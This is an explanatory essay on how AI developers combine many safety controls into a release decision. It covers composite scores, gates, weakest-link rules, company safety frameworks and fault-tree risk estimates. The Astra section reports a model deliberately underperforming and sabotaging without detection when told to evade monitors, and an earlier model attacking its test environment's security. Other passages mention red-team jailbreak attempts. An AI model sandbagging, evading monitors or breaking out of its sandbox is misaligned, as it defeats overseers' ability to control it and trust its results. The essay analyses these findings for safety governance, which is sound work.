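# How to combine many AI safety controls into one readiness judgment

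## What a readiness judgment is

A readiness judgment is a decision about whether a developer may release a particular AI system, with its controls, in a particular way. A control is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from the system. Controls can be technical, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, or organisational, such as a review by outsiders before launch.

Developers of the most capable models rarely rely on one control. The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, gives examples such as cleaning the training data, filtering messages and opening access in stages, and it adds separate duties to protect the model from theft. Each measure has its own kind of evidence, such as a block rate from a test, an auditor's opinion or a written procedure. A readiness judgment turns all of this evidence into a yes or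 a no. Statisticians face a similar problem when they build indexes of national performance, as do engineers when they judge a plant or a vehicle with several layers of protection.

### Company, model and release

Published verdicts on AI safety answer three different questions, and it is easy to take the answer to one for the answer to another.

One question is how good a company's safety practice is. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, addressed it in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, including whistleblower protection and published safety plans. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six domains, and the institute averaged the domain scores into an overall grade. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, came first with a C+. A well-governed company can still release a badly protected product, and the trade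 outlet eWeek cautioned in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* that such scores do not certify how safely any individual model performs in use.

Tests measure how well a model resists misuse, usually as a safety rate, which *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) defines as the proportion of cases in a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) to which the model responded safely. The scoring method in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) puts each test item to the model under several conditions. A user can then average all the responses or keep only the worst response to each item, which makes a model that fails rarely but badly look worse than averaging does.

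A readiness judgment decides whether a particular system may be released in a particular way now. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms on the same day. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers (separate AI systems that watch for misuse) diverting most requests about biology and many about hacking to an older model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, without the hacking safeguards. No score for the model alone could have produced both decisions, because the releases differed in their controls and users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page shows that the company keeps the same division for its current models.

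Test results informed the Fable decision but didn't settle it, because someone still had to judge whether the safeguards were good enough for the general public. Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks everything the safeguards block, and had found none. It also reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief trial. The company thought complete prevention was probably impossible and aimed to make any remaining jailbreak slow and costly enough to catch.

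The word "now" also matters because a readiness judgment can change quickly. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that less than three months before the release, Anthropic had held that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this kind. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 suspended on national security grounds within days of the launch. Anthropic later restored access.

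### Four forms of the judgment

The simplest readiness judgment is a checklist. An assessor lists the controls that should exist, ticks the ones that do and counts the ticks. This is quick and easy to audit, but a tick shows only that a control exists, so a filter that stops half of all dangerous requests counts the same as one that stops nearly all of them.

A weighted score allows for differences in quality and importance. The assessor grades each control, multiplies each grade by a weight and adds up the results. The total is a composite index, a single number computed from several scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates companies' written safety policies this way, with percentage weights on criteria nested within broader criteria. The standard manual for such indexes is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which Nardo, Saisana and colleagues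 (2008) wrote for the OECD and the European Commission. A counted checklist is also a composite index, in which the assessor has chosen to give every item the same weight. The handbook warns that equal weighting does not mean "no weights".

In the tier form, the assessor asks how dangerous the model is before asking how good the controls are. A tier is a level of capability or risk that calls for a specified set of controls. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* requires companies that sign it to define measurable tiers for each major risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers the most advanced models, also requires them to describe the safeguards each tier would need. A company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin, for example because tests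 may not have drawn out everything the model can do. Several developers use tiers in their own frameworks. Once the tier is known, someone must still judge whether the required controls work well enough.

The last form is a safety case, the engineering term for a written argument about the risk that remains once the controls are in place. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the British defence standard, which requires the argument to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Under that standard, the judgment applies to a particular release.

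*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a readiness judgment for a hypothetical AI assistant. Experts first write a set of harmful requests. A red team, hired to act as attackers, then tries to get the assistant to answer them, and the developer records how long each success takes. A second team measures how much time account bans would add. The developer uses these times to estimate how many would-be attackers would give up, and so how much extra harm to expect from releasing the assistant. The argument's top-level claim is that this expected harm stays below a stated threshold.

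Unlike most indexes, the method expresses quite different controls in one unit, the attacker's time, so adding them together is meaningful. But it covers less than the readiness judgment does. Clymer and colleagues consider novices with less than $30,000 who follow one path to harm, and they have to establish separately that no other path matters.

A safety case also shows who is accountable. Some risk always remains, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes how a "risk owner" in safety-critical industries decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. A readiness judgment can combine several forms; the *Code of Practice for GPAI*, for example, requires both tiers and a written justification for going ahead, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

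### How a total can hide a gap

In an invented example, two systems each have only two controls: a message filter, and security for the model's weights, the file of numbers a computer needs to run the model. Scores run from 0 to 10. System A has an excellent filter (9) and poor weight security (1). System B has 5 for each. Both systems total 10, average 5, and score two out of two on a checklist.

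Which system is safer depends on the route to harm, meaning the sequence of events that could lead to harm and the controls that stand in its way. A is better protected against a customer who types dangerous questions into the service, but it has almost no protection against a thief who copies the weights. The thief runs the stolen model on other computers, without the developer's filter, so the 9 counts for no more than a 0 on that route.

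The average hides this because the high filter score makes up for the low weight security score. Compensability is the degree to which a high score on one control can make up for a low score on another, and a plain average has a great deal of it. Changing the weights changes only how many points on one control make up for a lost point on another. If security counts three times as much as the filter, A drops to 3 while B stays at 5, but three more points on the filter would still make up for one lost point on security. The OECD handbook notes that weights in an additive index act as exchange rates between scores, although the people who set them usually mean them as measures of importance.

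Assessors have several ways to limit how much a high score on one control can offset a low score on another. A gate is a minimum that a control must meet whatever the other scores are. With a gate of 4 on weight security, A fails regardless of its filter score. A cap is softer and limits the overall result when a named component is weak. If a weight security score below 4 caps the result at 3, A gets 3 instead of the 5 it got from the plain average. The weakest-link rule goes furthest and sets the overall result equal to the lowest component score, which gives A a 1 and B a 5.

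*AI Sandboxes* (2026), a framework for judging evidence from simulated test environments, applies a rule of this kind. A weak step from software simulation to tests with real hardware caps any claim about performance in the field, however reproducible the simulation was. The framework also warns that strong grades on every component do not prove that the components are jointly sufficient. This warning applies to gates and caps as well. System B passes the gate in the example, but the arithmetic does not show that two scores of 5 are enough to make it safe.

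### The case for and against a single number

Saisana and Tarantola (2002) used a definition in which a composite indicator combines parts that share no meaningful unit and have no obvious weights. AI controls fit that description rather well. The OECD handbook adapts its list of pros and cons from their report.

A single number summarises a complicated reality for decision-makers and is easier to interpret than many separate indicators. It can show progress over time and lets users compare complex things. It reduces the number of figures readers see without discarding the underlying information, and gives both lay and expert readers an account they can follow. It also draws public attention to performance, which promotes accountability.

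But a badly built index can mislead, and even a sound one may invite simplistic conclusions. People can misuse an index to support a policy they already wanted, and the choice of indicators and weights can become the subject of a political dispute. If it is unclear how an index was built, it may hide serious failings in one dimension, as in System A, and make the remedy harder to find. An index can also lead to poor policy if it leaves out what is hard to measure. For example, the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot assess what companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

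The handbook quotes Sharpe's 2004 description of the two sides in this dispute. "Aggregators" think a single summary figure captures something real and wins attention. "Non-aggregators" would stop at a good set of indicators because they find the weighting arbitrary. The OECD and the Commission do not try to settle the dispute. They regard a composite indicator as a way to start a discussion and ask above all for transparency. In a note on its own later indexes, the OECD concedes that users often misread them because it is unclear how they were made.

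The objections matter more for a release decision than for a ranking of countries. People have time to dispute a ranking, and nothing happens automatically when a country moves from tenth place to ninth, but a pass mark on a readiness score can open a dangerous service to the public. *Safety Under Scaffolding* calls a single composite score "not a defensible basis for a deployment go/no-go decision". It proposes a table of safety rates instead, with a row for each kind of safety and a column for each way of deploying the model. The table keeps the gaps visible, though somebody must still read it and decide whether to release the model.

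The handbook's ten-step method makes each choice explicit, so it is useful even to a reader who distrusts the final number. In the first six steps, the builder defines what the index should measure, selects the data, fills in missing values, studies how the indicators relate to one another, puts them on a common scale, and weights and combines them. In the last four, the builder tests how far the result depends on those choices, returns to the underlying data to see what drives it, compares it with other measures, and presents it. A readiness judgment also has to lead to a decision, which the method does not cover.

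### An invented release with eight controls

Suppose a developer has trained a model that can give serious help with biological weapons. It wants to let customers send messages to the model through an online service while keeping the weights on its own machines. This release is invented, but its details are plausible. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of bioweapons questions was enough. The first four controls below also resemble those in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues.

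| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests |
| Message filters | Check requests and answers with separate classifiers and block the harmful ones |
| Account monitoring | Looks for suspicious patterns across a customer's messages, so that staff can suspend or ban the account |
| Identity checks | Establish who a customer is and make it harder for a banned one to return |
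| Security of the model weights | Keeps outsiders and dishonest staff from copying the model |
| Incident response | Limits the damage once something has gone wrong, for example by closing a loophole or cutting off access |
| Capability testing | Measures before release how much dangerous help the model can give |
| Independent review | Has people outside the company examine the tests and the safeguards |

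The eight controls work in different ways. A message filter can stop an attacker directly. Capability testing works indirectly, because if it underestimates the model, the developer may choose the wrong tier and install safeguards that are too weak. Independent review is also indirect, and its value depends on the errors it finds in the other seven controls and whether the developer then corrects them.

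## How AI safety frameworks reach a verdict today

The largest AI developers publish the rules for their readiness judgments in documents called safety frameworks. In its framework, a company names the dangerous capabilities it tests for, the levels at which it requires more protection, and the people who decide whether the protection is good enough. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use tiers to decide how much protection a model needs, and they sometimes treat particular requirements as gates. A small group of people at each company then judges whether the protections are adequate as a whole, rather than adding up scores for separate controls. Since 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic have left more and more of the decision to that judgment.

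### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Staff rated each model, both with and without safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, the model's ability to act on its own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The overall rating was that of the worst category, so a model rated low in three categories and high in the fourth was rated high overall. This is the weakest-link rule, applied to risk instead of safety. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if that rating was high or lower.

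The weakest-link rule prevented trade-offs between categories but not within them. To rate biological risk "with safeguards", staff had to consider refusal training, filters and monitoring together, and the framework had no formula for combining them. A very good filter could make up for poor monitoring before the rule was applied.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no overall rating. OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels because it had not used them in running the framework, and it moved persuasion to other policies. The framework now tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, each with two tiers, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the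 engineering work without human help once someone connects it to the right equipment.

Before OpenAI releases a High model, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development as well, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

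Staff first list the plausible routes to harm for the proposed release. They choose safeguards for each route, decide how to measure each safeguard and set a level of effectiveness for it. They report their findings and assess the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reads this report alongside one on the model's capabilities. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest changes. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

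Under this procedure, good protection against biological misuse can't make up for poor protection against hacking, because each category has to pass separately. A model rated High in biology must also meet separate requirements for weight security and protection against misuse. To argue that it has dealt with misuse, OpenAI can show that the model reliably refuses harmful requests, that monitoring catches offenders in time, or that the people with access are trustworthy. The advisory group decides how far strength in one of these makes up for weakness in another.

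The required level of protection can also change. The advisory group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor, and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The same eight controls could therefore fail one month and pass the next because a competitor released a model.

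In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic on the blog AI Lab Watch called the High standard "super vague" and objected that sufficiently minimising the risk would be the right standard for any dangerous capability level. The critic did not object to the general direction of the misuse safeguards, but found it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. The framework includes examples of safeguards and ways to test them, though OpenAI warns readers not to treat them as a definitive checklist.

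### How OpenAI decided to release Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the Critical tier for the first time. It announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. A model has Critical cyber capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a goal.

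OpenAI acted before it was certain, pausing internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls and monitoring all uses of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

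OpenAI also paused some training, at first for a different reason. During one of its hacking tests, AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. *Path to Astra* (2026) explained that OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements but kept some smaller runs on hold.

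In that post, dated 1 September, OpenAI concluded both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The company released the model two days later.

The evidence on Astra's capabilities was strong but not uniform. The model scored 100% on a benchmark that involves turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the test material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that the outside security firm Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets and that Astra solved none of the firm's seven hardest challenges, but OpenAI still chose the stricter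 tier.

The evidence on safeguards was mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment, where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security infrastructure. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI acknowledged in *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed.

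This matters because monitoring is supposed to catch what the model's training fails to prevent. OpenAI justified going ahead on the grounds that most of the evasion occurred when testers had asked for it, and that Astra was less likely overall than Sol to break security rules. These reasons are sensible, but they let better behaviour make up for weaker monitoring, and OpenAI did not publish how much better the behaviour had to be to offset a given weakness in monitoring. A weakest-link rule would have given the monitoring result far more influence, while an average might have hidden it. The advisory group and the leadership relied on an internal Safeguards Report. OpenAI published a summary of it, without details that might help attackers, but an outsider can't tell from the summary whether the decision was close.

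Another difficulty is that the framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. In practice, it delayed parts of Astra's development and continued others under stricter controls. According to the September post, the safeguards had to prevent malicious users from developing new attacks on hardened critical systems, and quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. But these requirements appeared in the same post as the verdict that Astra's safeguards were sufficient.

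OpenAI may have set the standard internally beforehand, but the public cannot tell whether it did, and a gate offers much less protection if a company can set it after seeing the results. OpenAI promised in August to revise the framework, but no new version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. OpenAI's November *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still sorts its assessments into High and Critical.

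### Anthropic's move to Risk Reports

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was closer to a checklist for each tier. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs) with lists of required controls. In later versions of this system, a model that could give serious help with biological weapons had to meet two ASL-3 standards, one for deployment (including filters and monitoring) and one for the security of the weights. It had to meet each one separately, so excellent filters could not make up for weights that were easy to steal.

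Anthropic loosened the lists well before it replaced the system. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2.0 (October 2024) replaced tests specified in advance with a general requirement to show that a model was sufficiently far from a dangerous threshold. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Anthropic also stopped prescribing many individual safeguards and instead described what the safeguards had to achieve.

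In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, of May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It argued that the biological threat depended on large numbers of people getting unguarded access to a model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. In effect, it lowered the requirement for one control because it thought theft mattered less as a route to harm. The argument is plausible, but it shows that a supposedly fixed requirement can change when the company's view of the threat changes.

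In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page that it was becoming harder to rule out a crossing with confidence, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, a complete rewrite.

Version 3.4, from July 2026, shows the current structure most clearly. Anthropic still lists capability thresholds, but beside each one it now gives both its own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry, and the two can differ greatly. For models that could help a well-funded team develop new biological weapons, it recommends security roughly at the fourth of five levels defined by the research institute RAND. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and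 to work with policymakers on detecting such threats.

Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The company now says it can't promise to follow the industry recommendations if others don't. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It still promises to delay when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay when all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own protection falls short of theirs.

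Anthropic now gives its overall verdict in a Risk Report, which it has committed to publishing every three to six months. For each threat, staff describe how the harm could occur, what the models can do and how they tend to behave, and which mitigations are in place and how well they work. They use this to estimate the absolute risk that remains, then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.

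For the invented release in the first section, for example, staff assessing the risk from biological weapons would first ask how much the model could help an attacker. They would then ask how much of that help would still get past refusal training, filters and account bans, and what a thief could do with stolen weights. Capability testing and independent review would affect how far they trusted the answers. Other threats, such as sabotage by the model, would need their own analysis.

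The policy is much less clear about how to combine the separate threats into an overall risk level. Its entire instruction is "We will provide an overall risk assessment." In the invented example, suppose staff judged the remaining risk to be very low for biological weapons, low for sabotage and moderate for automated research. The policy would allow them to call the overall risk moderate, under a weakest-link rule, or low, if they gave more weight to the other two findings. Anthropic described the reports as quantifying risk across its deployed models, but the policy doesn't require a number for overall risk.

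It also allows a kind of compensation that the older system did not, in which benefits can justify a risk that the controls have failed to remove. If Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, must both approve the report. In that case, the report must also compare Anthropic's models and mitigations with those of its competitors. The approval requirement is a procedural gate that controls who has to agree but doesn't change how much risk is acceptable.

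Anthropic still sets one minimum standard. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, it says it will keep protections at least as robust as its existing ASL-3 ones. For more advanced capabilities, it has found lists of required controls "overly rigid" and prefers to specify what a developer should have to argue.

A Risk Report is also not quite a readiness judgment, because it covers all of Anthropic's public models and some internal ones and doesn't accompany each release. Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis if a new public model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving relevant deployment decisions, which is closer to the decision described in the first section.

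### Google DeepMind and the EU code

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework combines capability tiers with a safety case. Its main tiers are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm if the company did nothing to reduce the risk. The company applies some mitigations before a model reaches a critical level, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. When a model reaches a critical level, the company reviews a safety case before an external launch. Google DeepMind (2025) described its broader assessment as identifying risks, analyzing capabilities and making "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". The tier determines when a safety case is needed, but the verdict depends on whether staff find the remaining risk acceptable.

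Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice also use risk tiers and a safety margin to decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. Systemic risk is the code's term for large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The margin has to allow for errors in the tests, later improvements in the model's capabilities, and safeguards that attackers may get around. If a risk isn't acceptable, the company can't go ahead until it has done more to reduce it.

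Each systemic risk is therefore a gate, and a company can't use a low risk of cyberattack to excuse a high risk of biological attack. The code also requires a decision about the overall systemic risk. This is useful because a model could pass every gate by a small margin and still pose too much risk in total. The code leaves companies to work out how to judge the total.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it complies with the code and with Californian law. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" of its approach, and the two documents overlap a good deal. In cybersecurity, for example, Tiers 2 and 3 of the new framework closely follow the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical definitions. But the new framework applies to much smaller disasters. It counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion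 in damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries.

OpenAI first runs automated tests and compares the results with preset scores that suggest a model has reached a new tier. Staff then look at other evidence, such as expert red-teaming, and make what the company calls a holistic judgment about whether the model has reached that tier. They consider how likely and how large the remaining harm would be with the safeguards in place, and they add a safety margin. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model without further mitigations. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI may deploy the model and records the justification the code requires.

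OpenAI's one example of a safety margin is that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It did the same with Astra in August. This margin applies to the choice of tier, but OpenAI gives no comparable example for the effectiveness of safeguards.

OpenAI lists harmful manipulation, such as election interference, as a systemic risk but has no tiers for it. It considers its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It also does not define "acceptable" numerically for any of the four risks it covers. OpenAI describes staff reviewing the tiers for each kind of risk when making the decision, but it describes no separate step for assessing the total risk.

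### From tiers to argued judgment

We can compare these rules by applying them all to the same case. Suppose the developer in the invented release has excellent message filters but poor security for its model weights, like System A in the first section.

| Framework | Rule | Effect of poor weight security |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tiers, then separate gates for security and misuse safeguards | Blocks the release if the advisory group and leadership find that security misses the High standard |
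| Anthropic, up to version 2.2 | Tiers, then separate gates for security and deployment | Blocks the release if security misses the ASL-3 standard |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A floor for known weapons; otherwise an argued overall risk, weighed against benefits | Breaks the promise to maintain ASL-3 protections; above that floor, raises a risk that benefits might still justify |
| Google DeepMind | Tiers, then a safety case and a judgment of acceptability | Weakens the case that the risk is acceptable |
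| EU Code of Practice | Tiers, then a gate for each systemic risk and a judgment of the total | Blocks the release if the remaining biological risk is unacceptable |

All five leave some room for judgment, because somebody has to decide what counts as poor security. Under a gate, a finding of poor security decides the verdict by itself, whereas in an argued judgment a good argument on another point may outweigh it.

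Developers have good reasons for wanting more discretion. Thresholds have proved hard to measure. In Astra's case, one benchmark had reached 100% and could no longer show how much further the model's abilities went, its replacement took extra work, and outside testers found limits that OpenAI's own trials had not shown. No single score could have settled whether Astra was Critical. Fixed lists of safeguards also become outdated. OpenAI's current monitoring includes detectors that read a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and a list written a few years ago might have required something less effective. Anthropic also says it can't yet specify in detail which tests or mitigations future models will need.

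Still, an outsider can check a list of safeguards more easily than an argument. A journalist or regulator can ask whether a promised safeguard exists, but if the company has promised a strong argument, they have to assess it themselves, often without seeing all the evidence. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

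Anthropic's commitment to outside review is limited so far. It must obtain a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a model capable of automating AI research and omits so much that public readers can't properly judge the report's conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review. Separately, about once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. OpenAI has begun to let outside groups examine its models and safeguards from within the company, as it reported in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November 2026. Public ratings by SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute help to compare policies and companies, but they can't replace access to the evidence behind a particular release.

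The older frameworks were not fully checkable. OpenAI's ratings of risk "with safeguards" were judgments too, and few outsiders could have tested whether Anthropic's weight security met ASL-3. A Risk Report that explains how an attacker might succeed and how much risk remains could be more informative than a completed checklist.

The loss of advance commitments is more serious. OpenAI had written that it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, so outsiders could compare its conduct in August 2026 with that promise. They would find it much harder to hold a company to a promise to weigh everything carefully.

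A developer can set firm rules and still rely on judgment. For example, OpenAI expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority monitoring alert is false, and it didn't need a complete theory of AI risk to write that rule. Similarly, a developer could let experts assess each threat and still announce beforehand that the worst threat will determine the overall level, or that no benefit can excuse poor weight security. Anthropic's current policy contains no such rule for its overall assessment. OpenAI has separate gates for security and misuse, but it hasn't published a rule for weighing a better-behaved model against weaker monitoring, the trade-off it faced with Astra.

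## Working out how the controls depend on each other

When OpenAI weighed Astra's better behaviour against its weaker monitoring, the two test results alone could not show how safe the combination was. The two controls together would be much stronger than either one if the monitors caught most of the rare cases in which the model misbehaved, but the monitors would add almost nothing if they missed those cases. An assessor therefore has to work out how the controls depend on each other before scoring any of them.

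### Placing the controls on each route

The assessor starts with the harm and works backwards to the ways it could happen. In the invented release, the harm is a biological attack that succeeds with the model's help. An attacker could get that help by using the online service as a customer, or by stealing the weights and running the model elsewhere. In a full analysis, the assessor would also look for other routes, such as misuse by an employee, and give a reason for leaving any out.

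A control can play one of three roles on a route. It is a backup when harm can follow only if it and the other controls backing it up all fail. It is a prerequisite when its failure alone is enough to allow harm. It is a supporting control when it helps other controls work but does not stop an attacker itself. The assessor needs a different rule for each role when combining the scores.

| Control | Misuse through the service | Theft of the weights |
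|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Backs up filters and monitoring | No credit once outsiders hold the weights |
| Message filters | Back up refusal training and monitoring | No effect |
| Account monitoring | Backs up refusal training and filters | No effect |
| Security of the model weights | No direct effect | Prerequisite |
| Identity checks | Support account monitoring | No effect |
| Incident response | Supports the other controls by closing loopholes | Little effect, because nobody can recall a copy |
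| Capability testing | Supports all the others by showing how strong they must be | Same |
| Independent review | Supports all the others by finding their errors | Same |

The same control can matter a great deal on one route and not at all on another, so a single label such as "critical" would hide that difference. Supporting controls also matter more than their name suggests. For example, an error in capability testing can weaken refusal training, filters and monitoring at once.

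### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

Engineers often draw this information as a fault tree, with the unwanted event at the top and its possible causes underneath. An "or" junction joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an "and" junction joins causes that must all occur. In the invented release, an "or" junction under the harm joins two branches, misuse and theft. The misuse branch ends in an "and" junction that joins four conditions: a capable attacker makes an attempt, the model doesn't refuse, the filters don't block the exchange, and monitoring doesn't stop the account in time.

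A cut set is a group of control failures that together leave a route to harm open. It is minimal if the route would close again when any one of those controls worked. Weight security and message filters form a cut set, because a thief could succeed if both failed, but it isn't minimal, because the failure of weight security would be enough. The invented release has two minimal cut sets:

- {refusal training, message filters, account monitoring}, for misuse through the service
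- {weight security}, for theft

A cut set with one member is a single point of failure, so assessors usually look at the smallest sets first. Filters aren't in the cut set for theft, so System A's high filter score in the first section could not make up for its poor weight security.

Supporting controls appear lower in the tree because their failure can cause another control to fail. If the assessor decides that account monitoring is useless without identity checks, the tree gains another minimal cut set, {refusal training, message filters, identity checks}. If a serious error in capability testing would make all three service safeguards ineffective, {capability testing} becomes a cut set on its own, and the three layers offer much less protection than they appeared to in the original diagram.

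### How often every layer misses

A fault tree shows which combinations of failures matter but not how likely they are. To estimate that likelihood, the assessor needs the joint miss rate, the share of dangerous cases that every layer of protection misses.

All the numbers for the invented release are illustrative. Suppose refusal training misses 10% of dangerous attempts, the filters miss 15% and account monitoring misses 20%. If the layers fail independently, a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the others miss the same attempt. The joint miss rate is then 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.003, or 0.3%.

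At the other extreme, the filters and monitoring miss every attempt that refusal training misses. The joint miss rate is then 10%, and it can't be higher because refusal training stops the other 90% of attempts by itself. The same three test results are therefore compatible with a joint miss rate of 0.3% and with a rate more than 30 times as high. The rate could even be zero, if no attempt got past all three layers.

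The truth probably lies somewhere between independence and full dependence. Suppose 5% of attempts are of a kind that passes all three layers, and the layers fail independently on the remaining 95%. To keep the overall miss rates at 10%, 15% and 20%, the layers must miss about 5.3%, 10.5% and 15.8% of the remaining attempts. The joint miss rate is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 × 0.105 × 0.158 ≈ 0.051, or 5.1%.

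Nearly all of this comes from the shared 5%. Refusal training misses 10% of attempts. The filters miss only 15% of all attempts, but about 55% of those that refusal training misses. Monitoring then misses about 92% of the attempts that get past both. A filter that performs well when tested alone can therefore be poor at catching what the model fails to refuse, which is its one job in the release.

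### The yearly risk of the invented release

To turn the joint miss rate into a risk, the assessor also needs to know how often capable people try to cause harm. If there is a 10% chance each year that a capable attacker makes a serious attempt through the service, the yearly risk from misuse is 10% of 5.1%, or about 0.5%. If there is also a 2% yearly chance of a theft that leads to harm, the total is about 2.5%.

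The assessor can now change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Yearly risk from misuse | Yearly risk from theft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.51% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Refusal training misses 5% instead of 10% | 0.50% | 2% | 2.5% |
| The three layers fail independently | 0.03% | 2% | 2.0% |
| The three layers are fully dependent | 1.0% | 2% | 3.0% |
| Half the risk of theft | 0.51% | 1% | 1.5% |

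Halving the miss rate of refusal training barely changes the risk, although it would look like a large improvement in almost any scoring system. The shared 5% still gets through, and the other layers already catch most of the additional attempts that better training would stop. Halving the risk of theft lowers the total risk by a full percentage point because no other control protects that route.

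These results depend on guesses. If the chance of a serious attempt were 50% a year instead of 10%, misuse would contribute slightly more risk than theft. But halving the refusal miss rate would still reduce risk very little, because the shared attempts would still account for most of the misuse risk. An assessor can sometimes be fairly confident about which improvement would help most while being very unsure of the total risk.

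The 5% also assumes a particular mix of attempts, and attackers can change that mix. If they learned to favor attempts that all three layers miss, the joint miss rate would rise even if the controls stayed the same.

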